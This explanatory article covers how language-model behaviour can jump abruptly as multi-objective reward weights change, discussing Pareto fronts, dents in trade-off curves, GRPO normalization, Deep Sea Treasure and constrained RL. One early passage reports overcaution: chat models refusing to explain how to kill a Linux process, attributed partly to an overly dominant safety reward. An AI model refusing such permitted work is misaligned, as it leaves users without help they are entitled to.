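# Abrupt changes in model behavior as reward weights vary

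## What is being weighed when a model is trained on several goals?

Developers usually want several things from a language model at once. A chatbot should help its user without giving instructions for hurting people, and a mathematics model should get the right answer without writing at excessive length. Reinforcement learning, the family of training methods discussed here, trains a model to increase a single number, so developers have to combine their goals into that number. Most multiply a score for each goal by a fixed weight and add the results. Sometimes a small change in a weight makes the model drop one behavior entirely and take up another, rather than shifting the balance slightly as developers hope.

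### Policies, rewards and weights

A policy is the rule a model uses to choose its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy sets the probability of each possible response to each prompt. The policy can be random, so the same question may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. A reward is a number that scores a response. With two goals, every response gets two rewards, and a policy's outcome is the pair of average rewards its responses receive.

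The weighted sum turns that pair into one score. For a chatbot with two goals:

score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety

Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) call this linear scalarization in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* and require the weights to be positive and sum to 1. The same form appears in work on language models, such as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026). *SURF* (2026) describes scalarization methods as widely used in practice.

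A weight works as an exchange rate. At w = 0.75, one point of helpfulness makes up for three points of safety. But whoever designs the rewards also sets their scales, so you can learn very little from equal weights without knowing the scales. In a tool-use experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the reward for correct formatting is 0 or 1, while the reward for a correct tool call runs from −3 to 3. With equal weights, correctness can still change the total by six times as much as formatting can.

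As w rises, the chatbot should make a graded compromise between refusing and answering in full. Suppose a user asks about the circuit for igniting a small charge from a distance, a question that a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker might ask. Near w = 0, the chatbot should refuse. At a slightly higher w, it might explain the general safety rules and point to the manufacturer's data. It would add more specifics as w continued to rise, until near w = 1 it gave the full circuit with the numbers.

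Responses in the middle of this range exist. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to train for them. OpenAI had trained its earlier model, o3, either to comply or to refuse, and o3 fully answered one wording of the fireworks question but flatly refused a slightly more suspicious one. GPT-5, trained with the new method, withheld the currents and resistances but named the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for vendors. These differences came from the prompt's wording and the training method, not from a change in weights. The new reward also multiplies helpfulness by safety instead of taking a weighted sum, so a response that scores zero on either one earns nothing.

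A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing too much. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, lists an overly dominant safety reward as the likely cause. Some chat models of 2023 declined to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and Lambert attributes such refusals to a mixture of training, the developers' data guidelines and the system prompt. Because refusals may have several causes, one overcautious model can't show whether the reward weights are responsible. Learning how behavior depends on w requires training several models at different values of w and comparing them.

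### The Pareto front

If we plot helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, each policy is a point. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on both goals and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, where improving on one goal means doing worse on the other.

Suppose a refusal scores 0 on helpfulness and 1 on safety, a full answer scores 1 and 0, and a good overview scores 0.7 on both. The overview lies above the straight line from the refusal to the full answer, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). A front that bulges outward like this is convex. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the refusal's weighted score is 1 − w, the full answer's is w, and the overview's is always 0.7. The overview therefore scores highest for every w between 0.3 and 0.7.

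With only three possible answers, the model changes in two steps. If it can give overviews of every degree of detail, the steps can disappear, so that a small change in w produces only a small change in behavior. Suppose the front is a quarter circle. At w = 0.5 the best policy scores about 0.71 on each goal, and at w = 0.55 it scores about 0.77 on helpfulness and 0.63 on safety.

If the overview is instead too vague to be much use but specific enough to worry about, it might score 0.4 on both goals. Neither the refusal nor the full answer beats it on both, so it stays on the front, at least among policies that always answer the same prompt in the same way. But it lies below the line that joins the two extremes, which makes the front non-convex. No weight makes this overview the best choice, because its weighted score is always 0.4, while the better of the two extremes scores the larger of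 w and 1 − w, which is at least 0.5. The best choice therefore switches from the refusal at w = 0.49 to the full answer at w = 0.51.

The critical weight is the weight at which two different behaviors score equally, which is 0.5 here. A flip is a change in behavior that is large compared with the change in weight that causes it.

Much of the machine-learning literature draws this picture upside down, with losses in place of rewards. Losses measure error, so lower is better. Korshunova and Degrave (2021) use losses in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, so on their plots the well-behaved front bulges toward the origin and the troublesome one bulges away from it. The outcomes that no weight can pick out lie above the joining line instead of below it. They call the troublesome shape "concave", and it is the same dent as the one in the reward plot.

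### How training uses the score

Nobody can write a formula that rewards qualities like helpfulness, so developers derive the reward from people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of its responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives the preferred response a higher score. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used roughly 10,000 example answers for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second, and another 31,000 prompts for the third. A developer with two goals can train a reward model for each and use the weighted sum of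 their scores as the reward.

A reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that chases it too hard will find its mistakes. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before the last step. The full objective is

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π is the policy under training and π_ref the reference policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are: take the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities that π and π_ref give to a response, and average it over the responses that π produces. The coefficient β is the price per unit of that distance, and a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. (Some papers use β for the inverse, so that a larger value sets the model freer. It is worth checking.)

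The KL divergence needed to make a behavior more common depends heavily on how often the reference policy already shows it. If answers are classed only as detailed or not, and the reference policy gives detailed answers 1% of the time, raising that to 50% requires a KL divergence of about 1.61 nats. Raising it to 50% from 40% would require only about 0.02.

Many recent training runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm gives each one an advantage:

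advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The subtraction and division together are called group normalization. According to Liu and colleagues, the usual practice with several rewards is to add them up and then normalize the total.

Dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a weight. Suppose all the responses to a prompt are equally safe and differ only in helpfulness. Multiplying helpfulness by w scales both the differences between their rewards and the standard deviation by w, so w = 0.1 and w = 0.9 give identical advantages. The weight matters only where the sampled responses differ on both goals. Liu and colleagues point out a related loss of information. In a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 yield advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do total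 rewards of 0 and 2.

### Three things that look like a flip

Researchers look for flips by running a sweep, in which they train a separate model at each of several reward weights and plot behavior against weight. This plot is easy to confuse with a plot of behavior over training time, because behavior can also change suddenly within one run. When Liu and colleagues trained a small reasoning model to be both correct and brief, it learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about 400 steps. The reward weights stayed fixed throughout, so neither change shows how the finished model's behavior depends on them.

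Suppose, then, that a sweep shows refusals at one weight and full answers at the next. There are three quite different explanations.

The best policy itself may change abruptly at the critical weight, with no intermediate behavior ever scoring highest, as in the bad overview example. Roijers and colleagues give a similar example about mining, in which one site yields the first mineral, another yields the second, and a third yields some of both but less overall. The owner may well prefer the mixed site, but there may be no prices at which it has the highest weighted sum. A finer sweep of the weights does not help, because 0.499 and 0.501 give the same two extremes as 0.4 and 0.6.

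With a KL penalty, the best policy may change steeply, but it changes continuously. *Advantage Matching* (2026) notes that for any β above zero the penalized problem is strictly concave in the policy's probabilities, and so has exactly one best policy. A true jump needs two different policies tied for best at the critical weight, so the probabilities must instead pass through the values in between as w changes, though they can do so very fast. The transition width, which is the range of weights over which the probability of a behavior climbs from 10% to 90%, is a useful measure of this. If the width is 0.02 and the researcher tries weights 0.1 apart, the change will look like a jump on the plot. Shrinking β makes the change steeper. As β approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the reference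 policy could produce, and a true jump can occur again.

Both of these explanations concern the best policy, but a third is that training ended at a different one. A single best policy exists when every probability can be set freely, but a network has to produce all its probabilities from shared parameters and may not be able to match that policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that in this situation a small β drives training toward a policy that repeats a few valid outputs. Korshunova and Degrave argue that on a front with dents, the starting point helps determine which part of the front a run reaches, and that a slight change of weight can lead to a different part even from the same start.

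The tool-use experiment of Liu and colleagues is the clearest demonstration that the algorithm can do this. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using ordinary GRPO, and again using a variant, already adopted by other groups, that omits the division by the standard deviation. The rewards and weights stayed the same. Averaged over five runs each, ordinary GRPO produced correctly formatted output 76% of the time and the variant 0% of the time. The variant's tool calls were also slightly less accurate (29.3% against 30.2%). An outcome that is worse on both goals can't be the best for any positive weights. These are scores on a test set rather than the training reward, but that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 points.

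Most sweeps are harder to interpret. The same team trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, holding the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under GRPO, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME competition problems by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty, because brevity is easy enough to learn that the model maximizes it almost regardless of its weight. That may be right. When they gave the brevity reward only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight fell. But this also changed which policy was best, so it doesn't isolate the training algorithm as the cause. A flat stretch followed by a rise, seen at four weights, also fits all three explanations.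 Distinguishing them takes more runs, some at closer weights around the change to see whether it happens over a range of weights, and others with different starting points and algorithms at a single weight to see whether the result stays the same.

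## Why can a weighted sum miss every compromise?

The best policy can change abruptly even if training works perfectly, as in the example of the vague overview. In a version of that example with round numbers, policy A scores 10 on the first goal and 0 on the second, policy C scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second, and policy B is a compromise.

Let w be the weight on the first goal. If B scores 6 on both goals, it wins between w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. If it scores only 4 on both, it never wins, and the best choice switches from C to A at w = 0.5.

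The developer may still want this weaker B. Anyone who needs at least 3 points on each goal has to choose it, because A and C each fail completely on one goal. But a developer who can only set w cannot select B.

The dividing line between the two cases is 5 points. A compromise just above it wins only in a narrow range of weights. If B scores 5.1 points on both goals, it is best only between w = 0.49 and w = 0.51. A researcher who tried only 0.45 and 0.55 would see the same switch from C to A as if B scored 4. So a compromise missing from a sweep may lie in a dent or just outside one.

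### Sliding a line across the outcomes

On a graph with the first goal on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, all outcomes with the same weighted score for a given w lie on a straight line with slope −w/(1 − w). Lines for higher scores are parallel to it, farther up and to the right. The best policy for that w therefore produces the achievable outcome or outcomes that the line touches last as it slides outward.

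Changing w tilts the line. If the front bulges outward in a smooth curve, the line touches it at a single point, which moves gradually along the curve as the line tilts. If the front has a dent, the line can rest on both sides of the dent, like a ruler laid across a bowl, but it can't reach the bottom at any angle. A slight tilt lifts the line off one side and leaves it touching the other.

The same argument works without a picture. The point halfway between A and C is (5, 5), which beats the weaker B on both goals, so it has a higher weighted score than B at every weight. Its score always lies between the scores of A and C, so at least one of them must also beat B.

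This reasoning extends to any number of policies and goals. If some average of other outcomes beats a policy on every goal, no set of weights makes that policy the best. If no average does, some set of weights makes it at least tied for best, although a few of those weights may have to be zero. (A policy that picks between A and C at random would actually earn the average, which is the subject of the next section.)

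Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for the two-goal case: a weighted sum finds points from all parts of the front only if the front is convex. They described this result as already well known. The optimization literature calls an outcome "supported" if some weights can select it and "unsupported" otherwise. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) uses a sweep of weights to find the supported outcomes, then adds scattered samples to look for unsupported ones.

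*SURF* tests weighted sums on two fronts that are non-convex throughout. Evenly spaced weights reached only the two endpoints of each front, while a different scoring rule, Tchebycheff scalarization, reached 16 distinct outcomes on the same fronts. One front was the same quarter circle that gave a smooth compromise earlier, but this test minimizes losses, so the curve bulges toward higher losses.

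Changing the units of a reward does not let a weighted sum select a compromise it would otherwise miss. If the developer triples every score on the first goal, A moves to (30, 0) and the weaker B to (12, 4). The critical weight drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but B is still below the line joining A and C, because stretching the plot keeps straight lines straight. At w = 0.25, B scores 6, while A and C each score 7.5.

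### Smooth changes, kinks and jumps

The shape of the front also determines how the best policy changes as the weights vary. In *A multiobjective optimization approach to statistical mechanics*, Seoane and Solé (2013) classified these changes by comparing them with phase transitions, such as the boiling of water. They minimize costs rather than maximize rewards, but the same classification applies with the front flipped.

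On a smooth convex front whose slope runs all the way from horizontal to vertical, each weight has its own best outcome, and behavior changes continuously as the weight varies. The change can still be so fast that a developer would see it as a flip, even though the front has no dent. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 made only a small difference on the quarter circle, but on the flatter curve $x^{1.1} + y^{1.1} = 1$, the same increase moves the best outcome from (0.53, 0.53) to (0.91, 0.12).

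A sharp corner in the front produces a kink in behavior, because the line can pivot on the corner over a range of weights without touching any other point. Behavior stays fixed throughout that range and starts to change outside it. The same happens where a front ends abruptly. Suppose the chatbot on the quarter circle can't score more than 0.8 on helpfulness, however much weight helpfulness gets. The best outcome reaches (0.8, 0.6) at w = 4/7 (about 0.57) and stays there up to w = 1. A plot of helpfulness against w bends at 0.57 but has no gap. Physicists call this a second-order transition. Such a kink could also explain the flat stretch in the brevity sweep by Liu and colleagues.

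A dent gives a jump. Seoane and Solé compare it to a first-order transition, like boiling, in which the density of water drops abruptly and liquid and vapor can exist side by side at the boiling point. The two policies on either side of the dent likewise tie at the critical weight, and everything between them is skipped. If d is the slope of the line that joins those two policies, the critical weight is

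$$w^* = \frac{-d}{1-d}$$

This follows from setting the slope of the sliding line, −w/(1 − w), equal to d. For A and C, d = −1, so w = 0.5. If the dent is only part of a longer front, behavior changes smoothly up to the dent, jumps across it, and then changes smoothly again.

A perfectly straight front is the borderline case, like a B that scores exactly 5 on both goals. *Multiobjective Optimization and Phase Transitions* (Seoane and Solé, 2015) describes one in a mathematical model of human communication, where speakers save effort by using few words and hearers save effort when words are unambiguous. On one side of the critical weight, the best language has a single word for everything, and on the other it has a separate word for each object. Exactly at the critical weight, every language on the front ties for best, including those that mix vague and specific words. A developer can't use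 this tie to get a compromise, because the slightest error in the weight leads to one of the extremes.

One front can have several of these features. In the same paper, Seoane and Solé used a search algorithm to look for networks that connect points on a circle with short paths and a small total link length. The extremes are a network that links every pair of points and a tree with the smallest total link length. The front between them has a dent in the middle, which makes the best network jump at a weight of about 0.34, and an abrupt end, which puts a kink in the network's behavior at about 0.59.

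Earlier researchers had minimized a weighted sum in a simpler version of this problem, where every link costs the same, and only two designs had seemed to matter, the fully linked network and a star with a single hub. Seoane and Solé (2015), in *Phase transitions in Pareto optimal complex networks*, examined the whole front and found other networks on it that were quite unlike either. They also compared three versions of the problem and concluded that the type of transition depended on the quantities being optimized, not on how much the network had to change. By the same logic, two behaviors that look very different need not have a dent between them, and a developer may be able to create or remove a dent by redefining a reward.

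### Deep Sea Treasure

Deep Sea Treasure, a small game designed by Vamplew and colleagues, is a standard test in multi-objective reinforcement learning whose set of best trade-offs has a concave region. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep and moves one square at a time. Each step subtracts one point from the time score. Reaching a treasure adds its value to the treasure score and ends the game.

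There are ten treasures, and the more valuable ones lie farther away. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the original values, which rise from 1 to 124, and notes that the front consists of the shortest route to each treasure. None of these ten routes dominates another. The table gives their weighted scores at two nearby values of w, the weight on treasure.

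| Treasure | Steps | Score at w = 0.12 | Score at w = 0.13 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | **−0.76** | −0.74 |
| 2 | 3 | −2.40 | −2.35 |
| 3 | 5 | −4.04 | −3.96 |
| 5 | 7 | −5.56 | −5.44 |
| 8 | 8 | −6.08 | −5.92 |
| 16 | 9 | −6.00 | −5.75 |
| 24 | 13 | −8.56 | −8.19 |
| 50 | 14 | −6.32 | −5.68 |
| 74 | 17 | −6.08 | −5.17 |
| 124 | 19 | −1.84 | **−0.41** |

At w = 0.12, the best policy takes one step and collects the smallest treasure. At w = 0.13, it travels 19 steps to the largest. The nearest treasure scores 2w − 1 and the farthest scores 143w − 19, so they tie at w = 18/141, or about 0.128. The other eight treasures are not optimal at any weight, and most fall well short. For example, the treasure worth 74 is 17 steps away and would have to be at most 11 steps away to be optimal at some weight.

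Results from learning algorithms match this arithmetic. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning using Sets of Pareto Dominating Policies*, Van Moffaert and Nowé (2014) trained with ten evenly spaced weights. From the 200th round of training onward, the weighted sum produced only the nearest and farthest treasures. Without discounting, the nearest treasure has the highest weighted sum at the two lowest weights, and the farthest has the highest at the other eight.

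Shah and Jeewa (2025) ran a similar comparison in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, using 11 weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaging the results over ten trials. Two of their methods used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each possible move and picks the best. One version combined the estimates for the two goals with a weighted sum. The other used the Chebyshev (or Tchebycheff) rule, which scores an outcome by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The last method, Pareto Q-learning, uses no weights. It keeps a set of undominated outcomes for each move, so a single run can learn many different policies.

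| Method | Solutions found | Hypervolume | Distance from true front |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 | 4.123 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.281 | 3.611 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 | 0.137 |

Hypervolume is the area between the outcomes a method finds and a fixed bad outcome, so a larger value is better. The true front has a hypervolume of 801.842. The weighted sum gets 97% of that area while missing every compromise, because the two extremes already cover most of it. Judged on hypervolume alone, the weighted sum would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

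Shah and Jeewa discounted future rewards by 10% per step, which changes the front. The treasure worth 124 is worth 18.61 after 19 steps, and the time penalty shrinks from 19 to about 8.65. Discounting moves the critical weight to about 0.303, so the four weights from 0 to 0.3 should give the nearest treasure and the other seven the farthest. Pareto Q-learning also seems to have done better than its score. Shah and Jeewa count ten outcomes on the true front and report that the method missed one, with a treasure value of 6.78 and a time penalty of 7.46. But the treasure worth 16 before discounting is better on both goals, with a value of 6.89 and a penalty of 6.13. The missing outcome is therefore not on the discounted front, and the nine that Pareto Q-learning found are the complete front.

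The weighted-sum runs visited some compromises early in training and later lost them. Shah and Jeewa suspect that the scoring rules are biased toward certain regions. The geometry is enough to explain why the weighted sum lost them, because a compromise can look best while the estimates are still wrong and then drop out as they improve. Chebyshev's poor result needs another explanation, since that rule can prefer outcomes inside a dent. Van Moffaert and Nowé point out that Q-learning relies on scores that add up from step to step, which Chebyshev scores do not, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

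The dent comes from the treasure values, and it disappears in a convex version that *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient* also lists. The values in that version rise quickly at first and then more slowly, from 0.7 for the nearest treasure to 23.7 for the farthest. With the same routes and no discounting, the best choice moves through the treasures in eight switches, at weights between about 0.21 and 0.61. Nine treasures are each the single best choice at some weights, and the one worth 20.3 can only tie because it lies exactly on the line between its neighbors.

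Researchers who want to test weighted sums often pick an easier version of this kind. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used a redesigned map on which each treasure is best for about 10% of weights, because only two policies can be best on the original. MO-Gymnasium, a widely used software library, takes its default values from a later paper and lists the original values under a separate "concave" version in its catalog, *Available environments*. So a good result on "Deep Sea Treasure" may be little evidence that a method can handle dents unless the researcher names the version.

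The game is also tiny, with only 60 squares the submarine can reach, and Cassimon and colleagues consider it too basic to represent practical problems. It confirms the theorem in a case where anyone can check the answer by hand, but it doesn't show how often the fronts of language models have dents. In Shah and Jeewa's other test, a game with three goals and an unknown front, the weighted sum instead found more solutions than Chebyshev did. Pareto Q-learning couldn't be used on that game because it stores separate estimates for every move in every situation. The game has too many of these combinations, and a language model has vastly more.

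### Where training comes to rest

So far the sliding line has picked out the best of all achievable policies, but training can't compare them all. It changes a model in small steps, each meant to raise the score, so it can settle on a policy that scores higher than similar policies but lower than a very different one.

Near the edges of a dent, where the front still curves outward, a policy can be locally best without being best overall. Seoane and Solé call such policies metastable, after states like that of very pure water, which can stay liquid below its freezing point. In their example with two competing regions, the new region is already locally stable at a weight of 0.3 and becomes the best overall between 0.43 and 0.5. But a search that started in the old region can stay there until a weight of about 0.8, when that region stops being stable.

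If the weight then moves back down, the search can stay in the new region well below the weight at which it first switched. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis. Researchers who save computation by starting each run in a sweep from the model trained at the previous weight could therefore see the switch at a higher weight on the way up than on the way down. A gap between those two weights would be good evidence of a dent.

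Plain gradient descent can also miss every compromise between two losses. Korshunova and Degrave picture the total loss as a tilted plane above a plot of the two separate losses, and training as a pebble rolling down it. Changing the weight only changes the tilt. If the front is convex, the pebble comes to rest at the same place wherever it starts, and a different tilt moves that place a little, but if the front has a dent, the pebble rolls to one end or the other.

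There is a balanced point inside the dent where the slope is zero, but it is a saddle point, which means that moving off the front from there raises the total loss, while moving along the front in either direction lowers it. A run would have to land exactly on that point to stay there, and any small disturbance would push it away.

Which end a run reaches therefore depends partly on where it starts, and the weight changes how many starting points lead to each end. Suppose the front between C and A is a quarter circle that curves toward the origin, with its middle at about (2.9, 2.9), and that a run moves along this front toward higher scores. At w = 0.5, the middle has the lowest score of any point on the front, so half the front leads to C and half to A. At w = 0.6, about 63% of the front leads to A, and at w = 0.9 about 93% does, though a run that starts close enough to C still ends at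 C.

If a researcher instead starts every run from the same model, a third of the way along the front from C at roughly (1.3, 5.0), training returns C for every weight up to 0.63 and A for every weight above it. The sweep shows one clean jump at 0.63, although the best policy changes at 0.5. With varied starting points, the same sweep would show a mixture of As and Cs over a wide range of weights. Neither plot shows the critical weight directly, so the researcher has to find it by comparing the weighted scores of A and C.

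The shape of the front depends on the model as well as the goals. Korshunova and Degrave ran their toy example twice, with the same two losses and training method but different models. Adjusting the weight gave a range of trade-offs with one model, but with the other, the runs fell into two clusters, each minimizing only one of the losses. A developer who switches to a new model can't assume that the weight will still be easy to tune.

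Their picture of a rolling pebble is a large simplification. Training moves through the space of the network's parameters, which may number in the billions, and it could get stuck there even if the front were convex. Korshunova and Degrave also argue that developers should not rely on weights to find trade-offs unless they can prove that the whole front is convex, which they consider hopeless for a neural network. That seems too strict, because if runs from several starting points give intermediate behavior at several weights, developers can use weights to find trade-offs in that range, whatever the shape of the front elsewhere.

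Korshunova and Degrave's practical complaint, that researchers usually plot only the total loss during training, is easier to accept. On that plot, a dent looks like a weight that needs more tuning. Plotting the two losses against each other would show the runs heading for opposite corners. It would also show when a compromise is only temporary. Korshunova and Degrave mention early stopping as a way to get acceptable numbers on such a problem. A run can pass through balanced outcomes on its way to a corner, and a researcher who stops it there can report a compromise that further training at the same weight would destroy.

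## Does a policy that randomizes still jump?

A random policy can fill the dent in the front that kept B, the weaker compromise with 4 points on each goal, from winning at any weight. A model that tosses a fair coin for each prompt and behaves like A on heads and like C on tails averages 5 points on each goal, which beats B. Biased coins give all the other points on the straight line from A to C. Once random policies are allowed, B is no longer on the front.

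The jump survives anyway. Suppose the policy behaves like A with probability p and like C the rest of the time. With weight w on the first goal, its weighted score is

$$10pw + 10(1-p)(1-w) = 10(1-w) + 10p(2w-1)$$

If w is above 0.5, the score rises with p, so the best policy always behaves like A. If w is below 0.5, the score falls with p, so the best policy always behaves like C. At 0.5, every mixture scores 5. Randomizing replaces the dent in the front with a straight line, but the best policy still jumps between C and A as w crosses 0.5.

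Near the critical weight, though, the mixtures score only slightly less than the best policy. At w = 0.51, a fair coin scores 5 and A scores 5.1, so a small extra term in the objective can decide which policy is best. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar example, with outcomes of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). At equal weights the two extremes tie, but a small bonus for randomness makes a nearly even mixture of them the single best policy.

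Some theorems are consistent with all this, though they can seem to contradict it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that if random policies are allowed and every goal faces the same environment, each Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the weighted sum for some set of positive weights. The fair coin does so at w = 0.5, but so do A, C and every other mixture, and an algorithm looking for a best policy can stop at any of them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, also point out that the weighted sum covers the whole front but, on a flat stretch, gives the developer no control over which point training returns.

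Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarization instead of the weighted sum. It minimizes the larger of the weighted shortfalls from an ideal point. If that point is (10, 10), the mixture falls short by 10(1 − p) on the first goal and by 10p on the second. The larger weighted shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at p = w. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.55 therefore raises the share of A-like behavior from 50% to 55%. With the weighted sum, all mixtures tie at w = 0.5, and the share is 100% at w = 0.55.

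### Corners, edges and the size of a jump

Most reinforcement learning problems involve more than one decision. A Markov decision process describes such a problem by its states, the actions available in each, the probability of each next state, and the rewards. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, so a problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies. Grand-Clément shows that the average outcome of any other policy, however random, is a weighted average of theirs. The outcomes therefore form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and each corner is the outcome of a deterministic policy.

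A policy's average reward depends only on how often it takes each action in each state, and doubling a frequency doubles its contribution. The frequencies of any random policy are a weighted average of the frequencies of deterministic policies. So, as with the coin toss between A and C, randomizing fills in the edges and the interior but adds no new corners, and the best weighted score always occurs at a corner.

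The result requires the transition probabilities to be the same for every goal, as when a developer scores one response for both helpfulness and safety. It can fail if the developer tests one policy in two different environments. In Grand-Clément's example, two actions swap their effects between the environments. A policy that picks an action by a fair coin toss at every step scores about 0.67 in one environment and 2.67 in the other, but a policy that tosses the coin only for its first action, then switches to the other action, scores 0.75 and 3. The set of achievable outcomes is still convex, but reaching all of them requires policies with memory.

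Each corner's weighted score is a straight line in w. The best achievable score at each w is the highest of these lines, so it is convex and piecewise linear, as Park and colleagues prove. For A and C, it falls from 10 to 5 as w rises to 0.5, then climbs back to 10. The curve has a kink at 0.5 but no gap, even though the best policy changes completely there. A researcher who records only the total reward at each weight can therefore miss the jump. Its size can still be read from the slope, which equals the score on the first goal minus the score on the second and here goes from −10 to 10.

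*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that two deterministic policies at corners joined by an edge differ in only one state's action, barring an exact coincidence among the rewards and probabilities. This result assumes that rewards are discounted and that an episode can start in any state. If two policies differ in one state, gradually changing the action probabilities there moves the average outcome along a straight line. If they differ in several states, changing all of those probabilities together almost always traces a curve, which can't be an edge because edges are straight.

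As w passes a critical weight, the best policy usually changes what it does in a single state. The size of the effect depends on what follows from that state. In the original Deep Sea Treasure, the starting square is the only one where the best destination changes at the critical weight of about 0.128. From every other square, the largest treasure is already the best destination by about 0.116. Those earlier changes don't affect the score because the submarine never visits those squares. The change at the starting square replaces a one-step trip with a 19-step trip.

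For a chatbot that gives one response to each prompt, every prompt can have its own critical weight. Suppose 1,000 equally common prompts have critical weights spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. As w rises through that range, the model changes its behavior on one prompt at a time, and the overall refusal rate seems to fall smoothly. If the critical weights all lie between 0.499 and 0.501 instead, the model will appear to change its behavior on every prompt at once in almost any sweep. The theorem holds in both cases because it limits each jump to one state but allows any number of jumps within a narrow range of weights.

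This crowding occurs in Space Traders, a small game that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020) designed for *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. The game has two goals: to deliver a shipment and return safely, and to take as little time as possible. On each leg the ship can take a slow, safe route, take a faster route with a 10% risk from pirates, or teleport instantly with a 15% risk of failure. Of the nine resulting deterministic policies, only three are best at some weight. The last column of the table follows from these policies' average results.

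| Outward leg | Return leg | Success | Average time | Weight on success at which it is best |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Teleport | Teleport | 72.25% | 0 | Below 0.985 |
| Teleport | Slow route | 85% | 8.5 | 0.985 to 0.989 |
| Slow route | Slow route | 100% | 22 | Above 0.989 |

Each row differs from the next in one leg, as the theorem suggests. But in a sweep with steps of 0.1, the policy would teleport on both legs at every weight up to 0.9 and take the slow route on both legs at 1. The sweep would skip the policy in between, so the two jumps would look like one.

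### When the right policy has to be random

In constrained reinforcement learning, a developer may want to maximize one goal while keeping another above a minimum average. Sometimes only a policy that randomizes does this well. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which earns 1 point on the main goal and loses 1 on the second. On the right, it earns 1 point on both goals.

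Suppose that 75% of episodes start on the left, and that the agent maximizes only the first reward but must keep the second at an average of at least zero. Always moving violates this requirement, while never moving meets it but earns an average first reward of only 0.25. Moving a third of the time meets the requirement exactly and doubles the average first reward to 0.5. The best probability of moving depends on how often episodes start on the left. If only 60% do, the agent should move two-thirds of the time.

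The usual way to enforce a requirement is to give it a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The algorithm adds λ times the second goal to the main one. For any fixed λ, this is equivalent to a weighted sum that puts a share of λ/(1 + λ) on the second goal. In the two-state example, moving from the left is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0, so the agent should always move if λ is below 1 and never move if it is above 1. At λ = 1, every frequency of moving is equally good, so no value of λ makes moving a third of the time the only best choice.

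Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) found the same problem in a simple patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can move from a central region, R0, to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin solves the task, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

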